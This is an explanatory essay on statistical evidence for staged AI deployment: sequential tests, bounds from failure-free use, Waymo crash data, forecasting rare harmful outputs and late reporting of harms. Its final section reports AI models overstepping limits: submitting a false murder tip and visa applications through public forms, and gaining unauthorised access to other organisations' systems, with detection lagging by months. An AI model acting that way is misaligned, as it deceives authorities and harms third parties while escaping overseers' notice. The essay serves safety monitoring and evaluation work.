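A staged deployment lacks most of an audit's other safeguards. No manifest can list sessions that have not happened yet, so the developer cannot sample at random from all future use. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) says auditors need "something to check against", which means the same ballots that voters had a chance to verify. A developer's logs may not record what happened after the user closed the session. If the test never reaches a conclusion, the developer has no full count to fall back on and can only keep the deployment at its current stage.

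A developer could audit past use by listing every session in the pilot, having people review a random sample, and reviewing all the sessions if the evidence remained unclear. This would check the automatic monitoring, but it would not test whether the pilot's results would hold in public use.

### Tests for AI systems

Software developers already use continuous testing to decide whether to roll out an update. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes "canary tests", in which a small random group of devices receives the new version while engineers compare it with the old one in real time. He argues that tests valid at any time suit this work better than checking only at a few planned times, because bad software harms more users the longer it runs. Choosing devices at random also avoids the bias of a hand-picked pilot. But many harms from an AI system take longer to appear in the data than crashes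 or slow loading, which show up almost immediately.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) studied auditors who choose each test case in light of earlier results and stop when they like. Such audits can't estimate average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases on purpose. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two hypotheses, each with its own e-process. The first is that the system meets a performance threshold in every subgroup above a certain size, and rejecting it means the audit has found a failure. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing subgroup, and rejecting it means the system has passed.

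A pass describes the result of one auditor's search. It certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search strategy is sure to eventually find a failing subgroup whenever one exists. The auditor must also set a search budget in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the auditor has used it up, no valid test can pass a good system more often than it is allowed to pass a bad one.

In one experiment, researchers weakened a simulated AI system's answers to chemistry questions and ran each audit 100 times. Adaptive auditors found the fault much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed the flawed system. An auditor told where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 cases. The researchers then audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88 percent of the time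 overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which ones were weak.

Such small samples are enough because the failures are common. The clinical audit required 83 percent accuracy. In a category with 58 percent accuracy, each error multiplies the evidence of a fault by about 2.5 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7, so the evidence reaches 20 after roughly 20 cases. Severe events are far too rare to detect with so few cases. The experiments also defined a failing subgroup as at least 5 percent of use, so the adversarial 2 percent in the earlier example could have been too small to qualify.

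*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* applies an e-process to a program that repeatedly writes and revises an answer. The risk is that a wrong answer eventually scores well by luck. The method collects wrong answers that scored well and compares each new score with theirs. It combines the evidence across successive attempts and releases an answer only when the combined evidence reaches 1/α.

The researchers tested the method on programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The method used the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was right. On 30 tasks that the model never solved, a rule based on the model's confidence released a wrong program 23 times, and a rule based on stable scores did so seven times. With α at 0.10, the new method released none, and it still released a program on 77 percent of the 148 tasks that the model could solve. Zero out of 30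 is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true false-release rate of up to about 10 percent.

One of the examples also shows how much the method depends on its assumptions. On a pattern-matching task, the model's wrong programs got the same high score ten times in a row. Each score multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, bringing it to 5.5, below the threshold of 10. Because the method counted each repeat of the same mistake as new evidence, the total would have passed 10 on the fourteenth attempt at that pace. The limit of ten attempts prevented a false release.

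The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, which saved 57 to 97 percent of planned runs, is designed to produce a narrow interval but does not limit the chance of a false call. Pilditch reports a simulation in which intervals meant to contain the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. The tool can also stop when the interval is no longer narrowing much, even if it is still wide.

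AISI's *Optimal stopping* says evaluators must present tasks in random order, because if the easy tasks came first, the tool could stop at a misleadingly high score before the model reached a hard one. The tool can shuffle the tasks, but doesn't do so by default. It is more cautious when successes are rare, but its usual 5-point interval is still far too wide for severe events, since an interval from 0 to 5 percent contains both the "safe" and the "unsafe" rate in the worked example. AISI suggests trying the tool on completed evaluations first, then having it report when it would have stopped, and only then letting it stop a live run.

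### When the system keeps changing

All of these tests assume the developer is testing one system. Each new version needs its own test, and the chances of a false call add up as they do over separate experiments.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, deal with this by giving each version a smaller share of a fixed lifetime budget. Version r gets a share proportional to 1/r², and since

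1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6,

the total stays within the budget however many versions follow. For a developer with a lifetime budget of 5 percent, the first version could use about 3 percent, the second 0.8 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. In the worked example, these versions would need about 3,900, 5,400 and 9,000 clean sessions. The requirement grows slowly because the evidence multiplies from session to session.

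Sun and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems that analyse data. They froze each proposed version and ran it on newly simulated datasets in which the right answer was known to be "no effect" or its equivalent. They deployed it only if the upper bound on its false-positive rate was low enough in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and they repeated the whole process 20 times. One system judged whether two drug products were equivalent, and the other decided whether to launch a feature in a shopping app:

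| | Drug products | Shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate without checks | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Highest rate with checks | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of the best achievable power kept | 82% | 96% |

Reusing one fixed set of test cases worked in the shopping example, but in the drug example it let through versions with false-positive rates above 5 percent in a fifth of the runs. In one shopping run, Claude proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17 percent. After the validator rejected this, Claude proposed allowing an early launch only if the p-value was very small and adjusting the threshold on the last day, which is similar to O'Brien and Fleming's method.

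The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, 24 of 690 other scenarios produced estimated false-positive rates above 5 percent, though none exceeded 5.8 percent. A developer of a general assistant has a harder problem, because it can't simulate public use well enough to know in advance which sessions will end in severe harm. It can still divide its allowed chance of error among versions, but each version will need new evidence from real use. A developer that updates its system every week may never finish testing a version before replacing it.

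### When the assumptions fail

A test that is valid at any stopping time still depends on its data and its model of how they arise. Suppose vetted partners experience one severe event per 10,000 sessions and the public would experience 20. A pilot with the partners will almost certainly pass, and the result will be correct for them but won't apply to the public.

The test can also be unreliable when severe events cluster. The calculation assumes that an unsafe system has at least a one in 1,000 chance of a severe event in each session, whatever happened in earlier sessions. Suppose instead that events come in bursts of ten, perhaps because a faulty software update affects many users at once, and that a burst starts on average once every 10,000 sessions. The long-run rate is still one per 1,000, but the system now has a 72 percent chance of passing by completing 3,330 sessions without a severe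 event, compared with 3.6 percent without clustering.

Small errors in the model can also build up. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* derives a limit of α(1 + Mε)^T on the false-release rate, where ε is the largest mismatch between the assumed and actual distributions at each step, M is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the evidence, and T is the number of steps. With α at 0.05, ε at 1 percent and M at 2, the limit rises from 6.1 percent after ten steps to about 97 percent after 150.

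Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a monitor to detect changes in five real data streams, including weather and traffic, while an algorithm corrected the forecasts of existing AI models. The monitor raised an alarm when its evidence reached 20. If the data had met the monitor's assumptions, at most about seven of the 135 runs should have produced a false alarm. All 135 produced at least one alarm, and half of the runs with the complete system did so within the first 460 steps.

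Like conformal prediction, the monitor assumed that its scores were exchangeable. When Han and Qu gave it artificial scores that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. When they ran the complete system on artificial data with no change to detect, it raised false alarms in all 60 runs. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so successive forecasts shared 95 of them, and the monitor's own decisions altered the algorithm that produced its scores. Han and Qu could not tell from this experiment which part of the loop caused the false alarms.

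Each alarm also made the forecasting algorithm adjust more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitoring system on data with nothing to detect and reporting how often it raises an alarm. A developer could similarly run its release test on simulated pilots with one severe event per 1,000 sessions, spread evenly in some pilots and clustered in others, and count how many pass. If far more than 5 percent pass, the test is faulty, and the developer learns this before relying on it to widen access.

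## How much trouble-free use shows that a severe failure is rare?

When severe failures are rare, a developer often has not seen one by the time it must decide whether to scale the system. Completing 10,000 sessions without one limits how high the failure rate could be, but does not show that it is zero.

### The rule of three

If every session has the same chance p of a severe event, independently of the others, the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

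(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After 100 operations without one, the true risk could still be about 3 percent. The approximation works well for more than 30 operations.

The pilot's 10,000 clean sessions give a bound of 3 per 10,000, 30 times the tolerated rate of one per 100,000. The developer would need 300,000 clean sessions to bring the bound down to the tolerated rate, or about 474,000 sessions in total if one severe event occurred and about 630,000 if two did. These figures assume that the developer tests the data only once. A method that allows repeated testing as data arrive needs somewhat more sessions.

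The bound can mislead anyone who treats it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If none of ten kinds of severe event occurred in 10,000 sessions, adding up ten separate bounds gives 30 per 10,000, although the bound for all ten together is still 3 per 10,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, an old model might cause two severe events per 10,000 sessions, while its replacement has caused none in its first 10,000. A developer that took the bound of 3 as the new model's rate would keep the old one, even though the new one is probably safer.

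### What a clean stage predicts about a larger one

If the next stage is ten times as large as the clean one, the bound allows

(3/n) × 10n = 30 severe events.

The n cancels, so the answer is 30 events whether the clean stage had 10,000 sessions or 10 million. A longer record lowers the bound on the rate, but expanding tenfold at every gate exposes enough new people to cancel the improvement. In the opening example, where access grows a hundredfold, the bound allows 300 events.

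Most systems with a clean record will do better than the bound. A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the next stage is clean too. It needs a prior, and the simplest is the *uniform prior*, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of k clean sessions in a row is 1/(k + 1). The chance of n clean sessions followed by m more is therefore 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing by the chance of the first n gives

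P(next m are clean, given that n were) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If the next stage is as large as the record so far, it has about an even chance of having no severe failures. That chance falls to about 9 percent if the stage is ten times as large as the record, and to about 1 percent if it is a hundred times as large. In the tenfold case, the developer should expect around ten severe failures, with about a 6 percent chance of 30 or more.

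### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior implies that half of all systems fail in more than half of their sessions, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to failure rates near zero. Using it raises the estimated chance of no failures in a stage with ten times as many sessions as all those so far from 9 to 30 percent. Nothing in the data shows which prior is better.

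A belief that the failure may be impossible changes the answer far more. A developer might think there is some chance that its agent cannot delete a customer's database, because another program controls the agent's permissions. The table shows the chance of 100,000 further clean sessions after a clean pilot of 10,000:

| Prior belief | Chance that the next stage is clean |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 9% |
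| Jeffreys | 30% |
| 1% chance that failure is impossible, otherwise uniform | 99% |
| 10% chance that failure is impossible, otherwise uniform | 99.9% |

The jump to 99 percent comes from the uniform part of the prior, which implies that nearly every system capable of failing would have failed within 10,000 sessions. A pilot without failures therefore shifts almost all the probability to the hypothesis that failure is impossible. But the developer had no reason to think that systems capable of failing do so that often, and the dangerous ones are those that fail rarely enough to get through the pilot.

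*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this mistake. Zhao, Robu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that assessors can usually defend only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. The method considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

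For the developer, let θ be the prior chance that failure is impossible and r the size of the next stage relative to the clean record. If a fallible system would have produced that record with probability x, the chance that the next stage is clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)x^(1 + r)] / [θ + (1 − θ)x].

The conservative answer uses the value of x that makes this smallest:

| Prior chance that failure is impossible | Next stage a tenth of the record | Equal to the record | Ten times the record |
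|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

A 10 percent belief that the system is infallible, which gave 99.9 percent earlier, now guarantees only a 16 percent chance of getting through the next 100,000 sessions without a severe event. In this worst case, a fallible system has an average of one severe event per 24,000 sessions. It has about a two-thirds chance of getting through the pilot without one, and then less than a 2 percent chance of getting through the next 100,000 sessions.

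### Lessons from safety-critical software

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Some safety-critical software had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's original paper on the subject, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this from use alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

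*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that engineers often cannot demonstrate that software meets ultrahigh dependability requirements, even where they might be able to build software that does. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

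When safety-critical software fails during testing, its developers usually have to find and fix the fault. They could then treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. That is cautious in giving no credit for the clean sessions before the failure, but it also ignores the failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) showed that starting again is not always conservative, and proposed Bayesian rules for the length of the next test.

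A new system needs 300,000 clean sessions to bring the bound down to one failure per 100,000. If it fails at session 10,000, and the developer cautiously assumes that the repair made no difference, it needs 474,000 sessions in total under a uniform prior, or 464,000 more, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. If the failure comes at session 250,000, the system needs only 224,000 more, so repeating the test would be stricter than necessary. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case even the longer test may be too short.

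Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied conservative Bayesian inference to staged deployment, in a method they call "bootstrapping" confidence. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the operator calculates a lower bound on the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited future period. The operator keeps early use small. If the system runs safely, that record supports stronger predictions, which can justify wider use.

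Whether this works depends on how large each stage is compared with the record so far, as the table above shows. For a developer with a 10 percent prior belief, the guarantee stays at 16 percent if every stage is ten times the record so far, however many stages have been clean. If the stages stay the same size, the guarantee for the next stage reaches 90 percent after the tenth clean one. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar dependence on the ratio of past to future use when the assessor believes only that the failure probability is very low. The choice of stage size also depends on costs and benefits, which a later section covers.

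All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use, and the adversarial users described earlier would violate that assumption. If they supplied only 300 of 300,000 clean pilot sessions, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1 percent. If they then made up 2 percent of public use, they alone could cause up to 20 severe events per 100,000 sessions, compared with a bound of one per 100,000 for the pilot as a whole. A developer that updates the system can rely on the old record only if it has some argument that the new version is no worse.

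### Self-driving cars

Road traffic offers the best measurements of how a clean record builds up, because crashes are fairly easy to recognise and the exposure is simply miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces their figures:

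| Miles needed for 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

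Zhao and colleagues recalculated RAND's figure of 275 million miles using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million. A uniform prior gives almost exactly RAND's figure. They also found that no amount of driving could establish a death rate lower than the one the assessor initially had confidence in, because the conservative calculation assigns no probability to lower rates.

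Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now roughly reached RAND's first mileage threshold. According to Waymo's safety data hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three, a reduction of 95 percent. With only three serious crashes, the 95 percent interval for that reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, if we treat the human benchmark as exact. Crashes causing any injury fell by 82 percent, from about 1,020 to 180.

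The reductions in individual cities need more care. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in three of them, but the rule of three gives very different bounds:

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
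| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record is strong evidence in Los Angeles but weaker evidence in Atlanta, where human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. The true rate of serious crashes in Atlanta could still be higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day and that its cities have little snow. It also pools data from all versions of its software, so if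 the latest version were less safe, that could take time to show.

Waymo's early results have held up. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. After 38 times that distance, the reduction is 82 percent, even though Waymo has since entered new cities. But Waymo's total mileage grows gradually. It rose by less than a quarter between March and June, from just over 220 million miles to 271 million, whereas an AI developer might expand access tenfold or more in one step.

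The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicates from crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample.

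IIHS concluded that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that a rate per mile supports a comparison only if the benchmark matches the roads, places and conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations because Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. It also reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

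Another dispute concerns mistakes that people would rarely make. An article in Bloomberg mentioned driverless cars entering floodwater and an active crime scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that one has to weigh how often such mistakes happen against the human mistakes the cars avoid. That is a good answer for crashes as a whole, because the totals include unusual ones, but it is less reassuring for a kind of disaster too rare to have appeared in them yet.

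Waymo's death rate is still hard to compare with that of human drivers. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, so even a record with no deaths would only just show with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them separately. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average driver. At its 2026 pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the company covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Many AI systems accumulate sessions much faster than Waymo accumulates miles, but few have such a clear definition of harm or a human benchmark to compare with.

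### Getting more from each session

A bare count treats a session that almost ended in disaster like any other clean session. Developers can learn faster by recording *near misses*, events that could have caused severe harm but did not:

severe-event rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become severe.

The rate of near misses is easier to measure than the rate of severe failures because near misses are more common, but the developer then has to know what share of them would have become severe failures. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from about one disengagement (a handover to a human driver) per 60,000 test miles at Waymo in 2023. It assumes that 2 to 8 percent of these would otherwise have ended in a collision, which gives one potential collision every 750,000 to 3 million miles. The fourfold range comes entirely from the assumed share.

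A near-miss rate can also fall without the system becoming safer. Zhao and colleagues warn that measuring safety by disengagements is misleading and encourages companies to reduce disengagements rather than danger. As a system improves, its human supervisors may trust it more and fail to step in when they should. An AI developer that rewards teams for reporting fewer near misses could end up with fewer reports but the same risk.

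A *precursor event* is an early step in a chain that can lead to severe harm. An agent might try to delete a database 20 times in 10,000 sessions, with a confirmation step stopping it each time. If that step fails once per 100 attempts, the developer can estimate a rate of 2 deletions per 100,000 sessions before any deletion happens. This estimate assumes that the 1 percent failure rate applies to these attempts. If a confusing instruction both causes the attempt and leads the user to approve it, the step might fail one time in five, and the rate would be 40 per 100,000.

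Developers can also create difficult situations deliberately. If a car meets a certain hazard once per 10,000 miles, 300 tests of that hazard without a failure suggest that the car fails in at most 1 percent of such encounters, or once per million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 3 million miles to provide the same evidence. As with the paid attackers described earlier, the result depends on how realistic the tests are and how accurately developers estimate the hazard's frequency.

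*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assesses Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only six of 14 required skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A clean result would have been harder to interpret, because the tests might have missed an important hazard.

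*CUBICS* (2026) combines these kinds of evidence by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation and updating it as results arrive. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The method helps most when the developer can recognise the situations in advance and tell them apart during use.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

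Language models offer another source of evidence. The same request can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next, so a developer can measure the probability of a harmful answer even if it has never seen one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small sample to forecast the highest value among many more requests:

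1. Draw a sample of requests from the kind of use the system will face.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
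5. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one request in 100,000.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

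The method depends on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The theory gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail, and a small sample may not reach that far.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's 2024 models and their base versions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their misuse forecasts were that close 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had larger errors and underestimated the risk 72 percent of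 the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

A factor of ten is a large error for a developer whose system is near its limit, and some errors were much larger. Forecasts also vary with the sample, because they depend on only ten requests. They are probably most useful as a warning, since a steep line can show that failures will appear at a larger scale even if the test found none.

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. A new jailbreak after release would break both assumptions. The developer must also name the harmful behaviour in advance and recognise it in the model's output, so the method cannot forecast failures that nobody has thought to measure.

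## What if reports of harm arrive late?

Every bound in the previous section treated a session as clean if nobody had reported a harm from it. But last week's sessions may have caused harms that nobody will report until next month. The *reporting lag* is the time between a harm and its appearance in the data. While use of a system is growing, this lag makes the system look safer than it is, even if the developer eventually hears about every harm.

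### How much a growing deployment hides

Suppose use grows exponentially at a rate r, so the total number of sessions by time t is proportional to e^(rt), and a constant share of sessions cause harm. If the developer hears of each harm a time T after the session, today's reports cover only the sessions before t − T. The share of harms already caused that the developer can see is therefore

e^(r(t − T)) / e^(rt) = e^(−rT).

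If use doubles every month and reports of harm take two months to arrive, the developer knows about only roughly a quarter of the harms, including severe ones, that have already happened.

When delays vary, the visible share is the average of e^(−rT) over all harms. Suppose half of the harms surface immediately and half take four months. The average delay is still two months, but the developer now sees about 53 percent of the harms, including all of the quick ones and only 6 percent of the slow ones. It may therefore wrongly conclude that the system rarely causes slow harms.

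A staged deployment grows in jumps, which can make the distortion much worse. Suppose an assistant causes harm in one session per 1,000, and reports take exactly two months. The developer runs a pilot with 10,000 sessions a month for three months, then expands to a million sessions a month:

| End of month | Sessions so far | Harms reported | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 10 | 1 per 3,000 |
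| 4 | 1,030,000 | 20 | 1 per 51,500 |
| 5 | 2,030,000 | 30 | 1 per 67,700 |
| 6 | 3,030,000 | 1,030 | 1 per 2,900 |

The apparent rate falls sharply after the expansion because a million new sessions are counted before any harms from them are reported. A developer might take the drop as a reason to widen access again in month 5. The sudden rise in month 6 could then look like the result of a bad update, even though the assistant's actual rate of harm has not changed.

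### Early death rates in epidemics

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how deadly a new disease is by dividing deaths by known cases. Many recent patients are still ill, and some of them will die. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, with deaths recorded three weeks after cases. The simple ratio is then too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8.

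Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, correct the ratio of deaths to cases by dividing it by the share of eventual deaths that have already occurred. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean T, that share is 1/(1 + rT), where r is the growth rate of cases. They tested the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, which eventually killed 302 of 1,755 patients, or 17.2 percent. Using cases and deaths up to 27 March and an average delay of 35.9 days, they estimated 18.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 10.5 to 28.1 percent. Their estimates from the first days of the outbreak were too high.

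The correction depends on the delay, which is hard to know for a new disease. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 2 of 399 confirmed American patients had died by 1 May, a ratio of 0.5 percent. Nishiura and colleagues corrected this to 1.23 percent, but other plausible assumptions about the delay gave ratios from 0.81 to 4.48 percent. The correction changed Canada's June ratio much less, from 0.13 to 0.18 percent, because fewer of its cases were recent.

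They also calculated an upper bound on the death rate for the United States, which had 42 confirmed cases and no deaths by 21 April. The 95 percent upper bound would have been about 7 percent if they had ignored the delay. Accounting for the delay raised it to 21 percent, because the 42 cases provided only as much evidence as about 13 cases with known outcomes.

The same adjustment applies to the rule of three. If only a quarter of harms have had time to surface, 10,000 apparently clean sessions count as 2,500, and the upper bound rises from 3 to 12 per 10,000. To bring the bound down to one per 100,000, the developer would need 1.2 million apparently clean sessions instead of 300,000.

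Counting only cases with a known outcome can overstate the death rate. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* gives an example based on Ebola that assumes deaths come after nine days on average and recoveries after 17. If the epidemic doubles every 20 days, dividing deaths by all reported cases gives a rate about 24 percent too low, while dividing them by finished cases gives one about 5 percent too high. A developer that counted only closed complaints could overstate or understate the rate of serious harm, depending on whether it closes serious complaints faster or more slowly than others.

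### Harms that nobody reports

Waiting eventually removes the error from delay, but it does nothing about harms that never reach the developer. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to the AI system and report it. Suppose people notice half of the harms, connect 40 percent of those to the system, and report half of those. The detection probability q is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If u is the share of reportable harms that have already surfaced, then

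expected reports = q × u × actual harms.

With u at one-quarter, the developer hears of one harm in 40. Even after a long wait, it hears of only one in ten, so it needs 3 million sessions with no reported harm to get the same evidence that 300,000 would provide with perfect detection.

Lipsitch and colleagues point out that mild cases of a disease tend to go unrecorded, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is. For epidemiologists, this error often partly offsets the effect of late death reports. An AI developer usually logs every session automatically, so its count of sessions is nearly complete and most of the missing evidence concerns harm. Delay and poor detection therefore both make its system look safer than it is.

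The developer can measure detection by planting simulated incidents and counting how many its monitoring finds. It can also compare two independent sources. If user complaints reveal 20 harms, a review of logs reveals 30, and six appear in both, then complaints revealed 20 percent of the harms found in the logs. They probably revealed a similar share of all harms, which would put the total at about 100. But harms that are hard to spot in complaints may also be hard to spot in logs, and then the true total is higher.

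### Two months in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

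Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and it notified them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label limited the damage, but it also made anyone outside Anthropic unlikely to discover what had happened.

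Other incidents took longer to surface. An Anthropic model submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May and 19 more in August, and the company told the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the incidents the company had identified had minimal real-world impact. They happened during its own tests and internal work, where it should have had unusually good records. Detection may well be slower when customers run the system on their own computers.

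Anthropic also missed a more serious incident in its first search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found this set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

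Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that finds four out of four incidents could still have as little as a 47 percent chance of detecting each one, at 95 percent confidence. The incidents Anthropic already knew about may also have been easier to find than any it missed.

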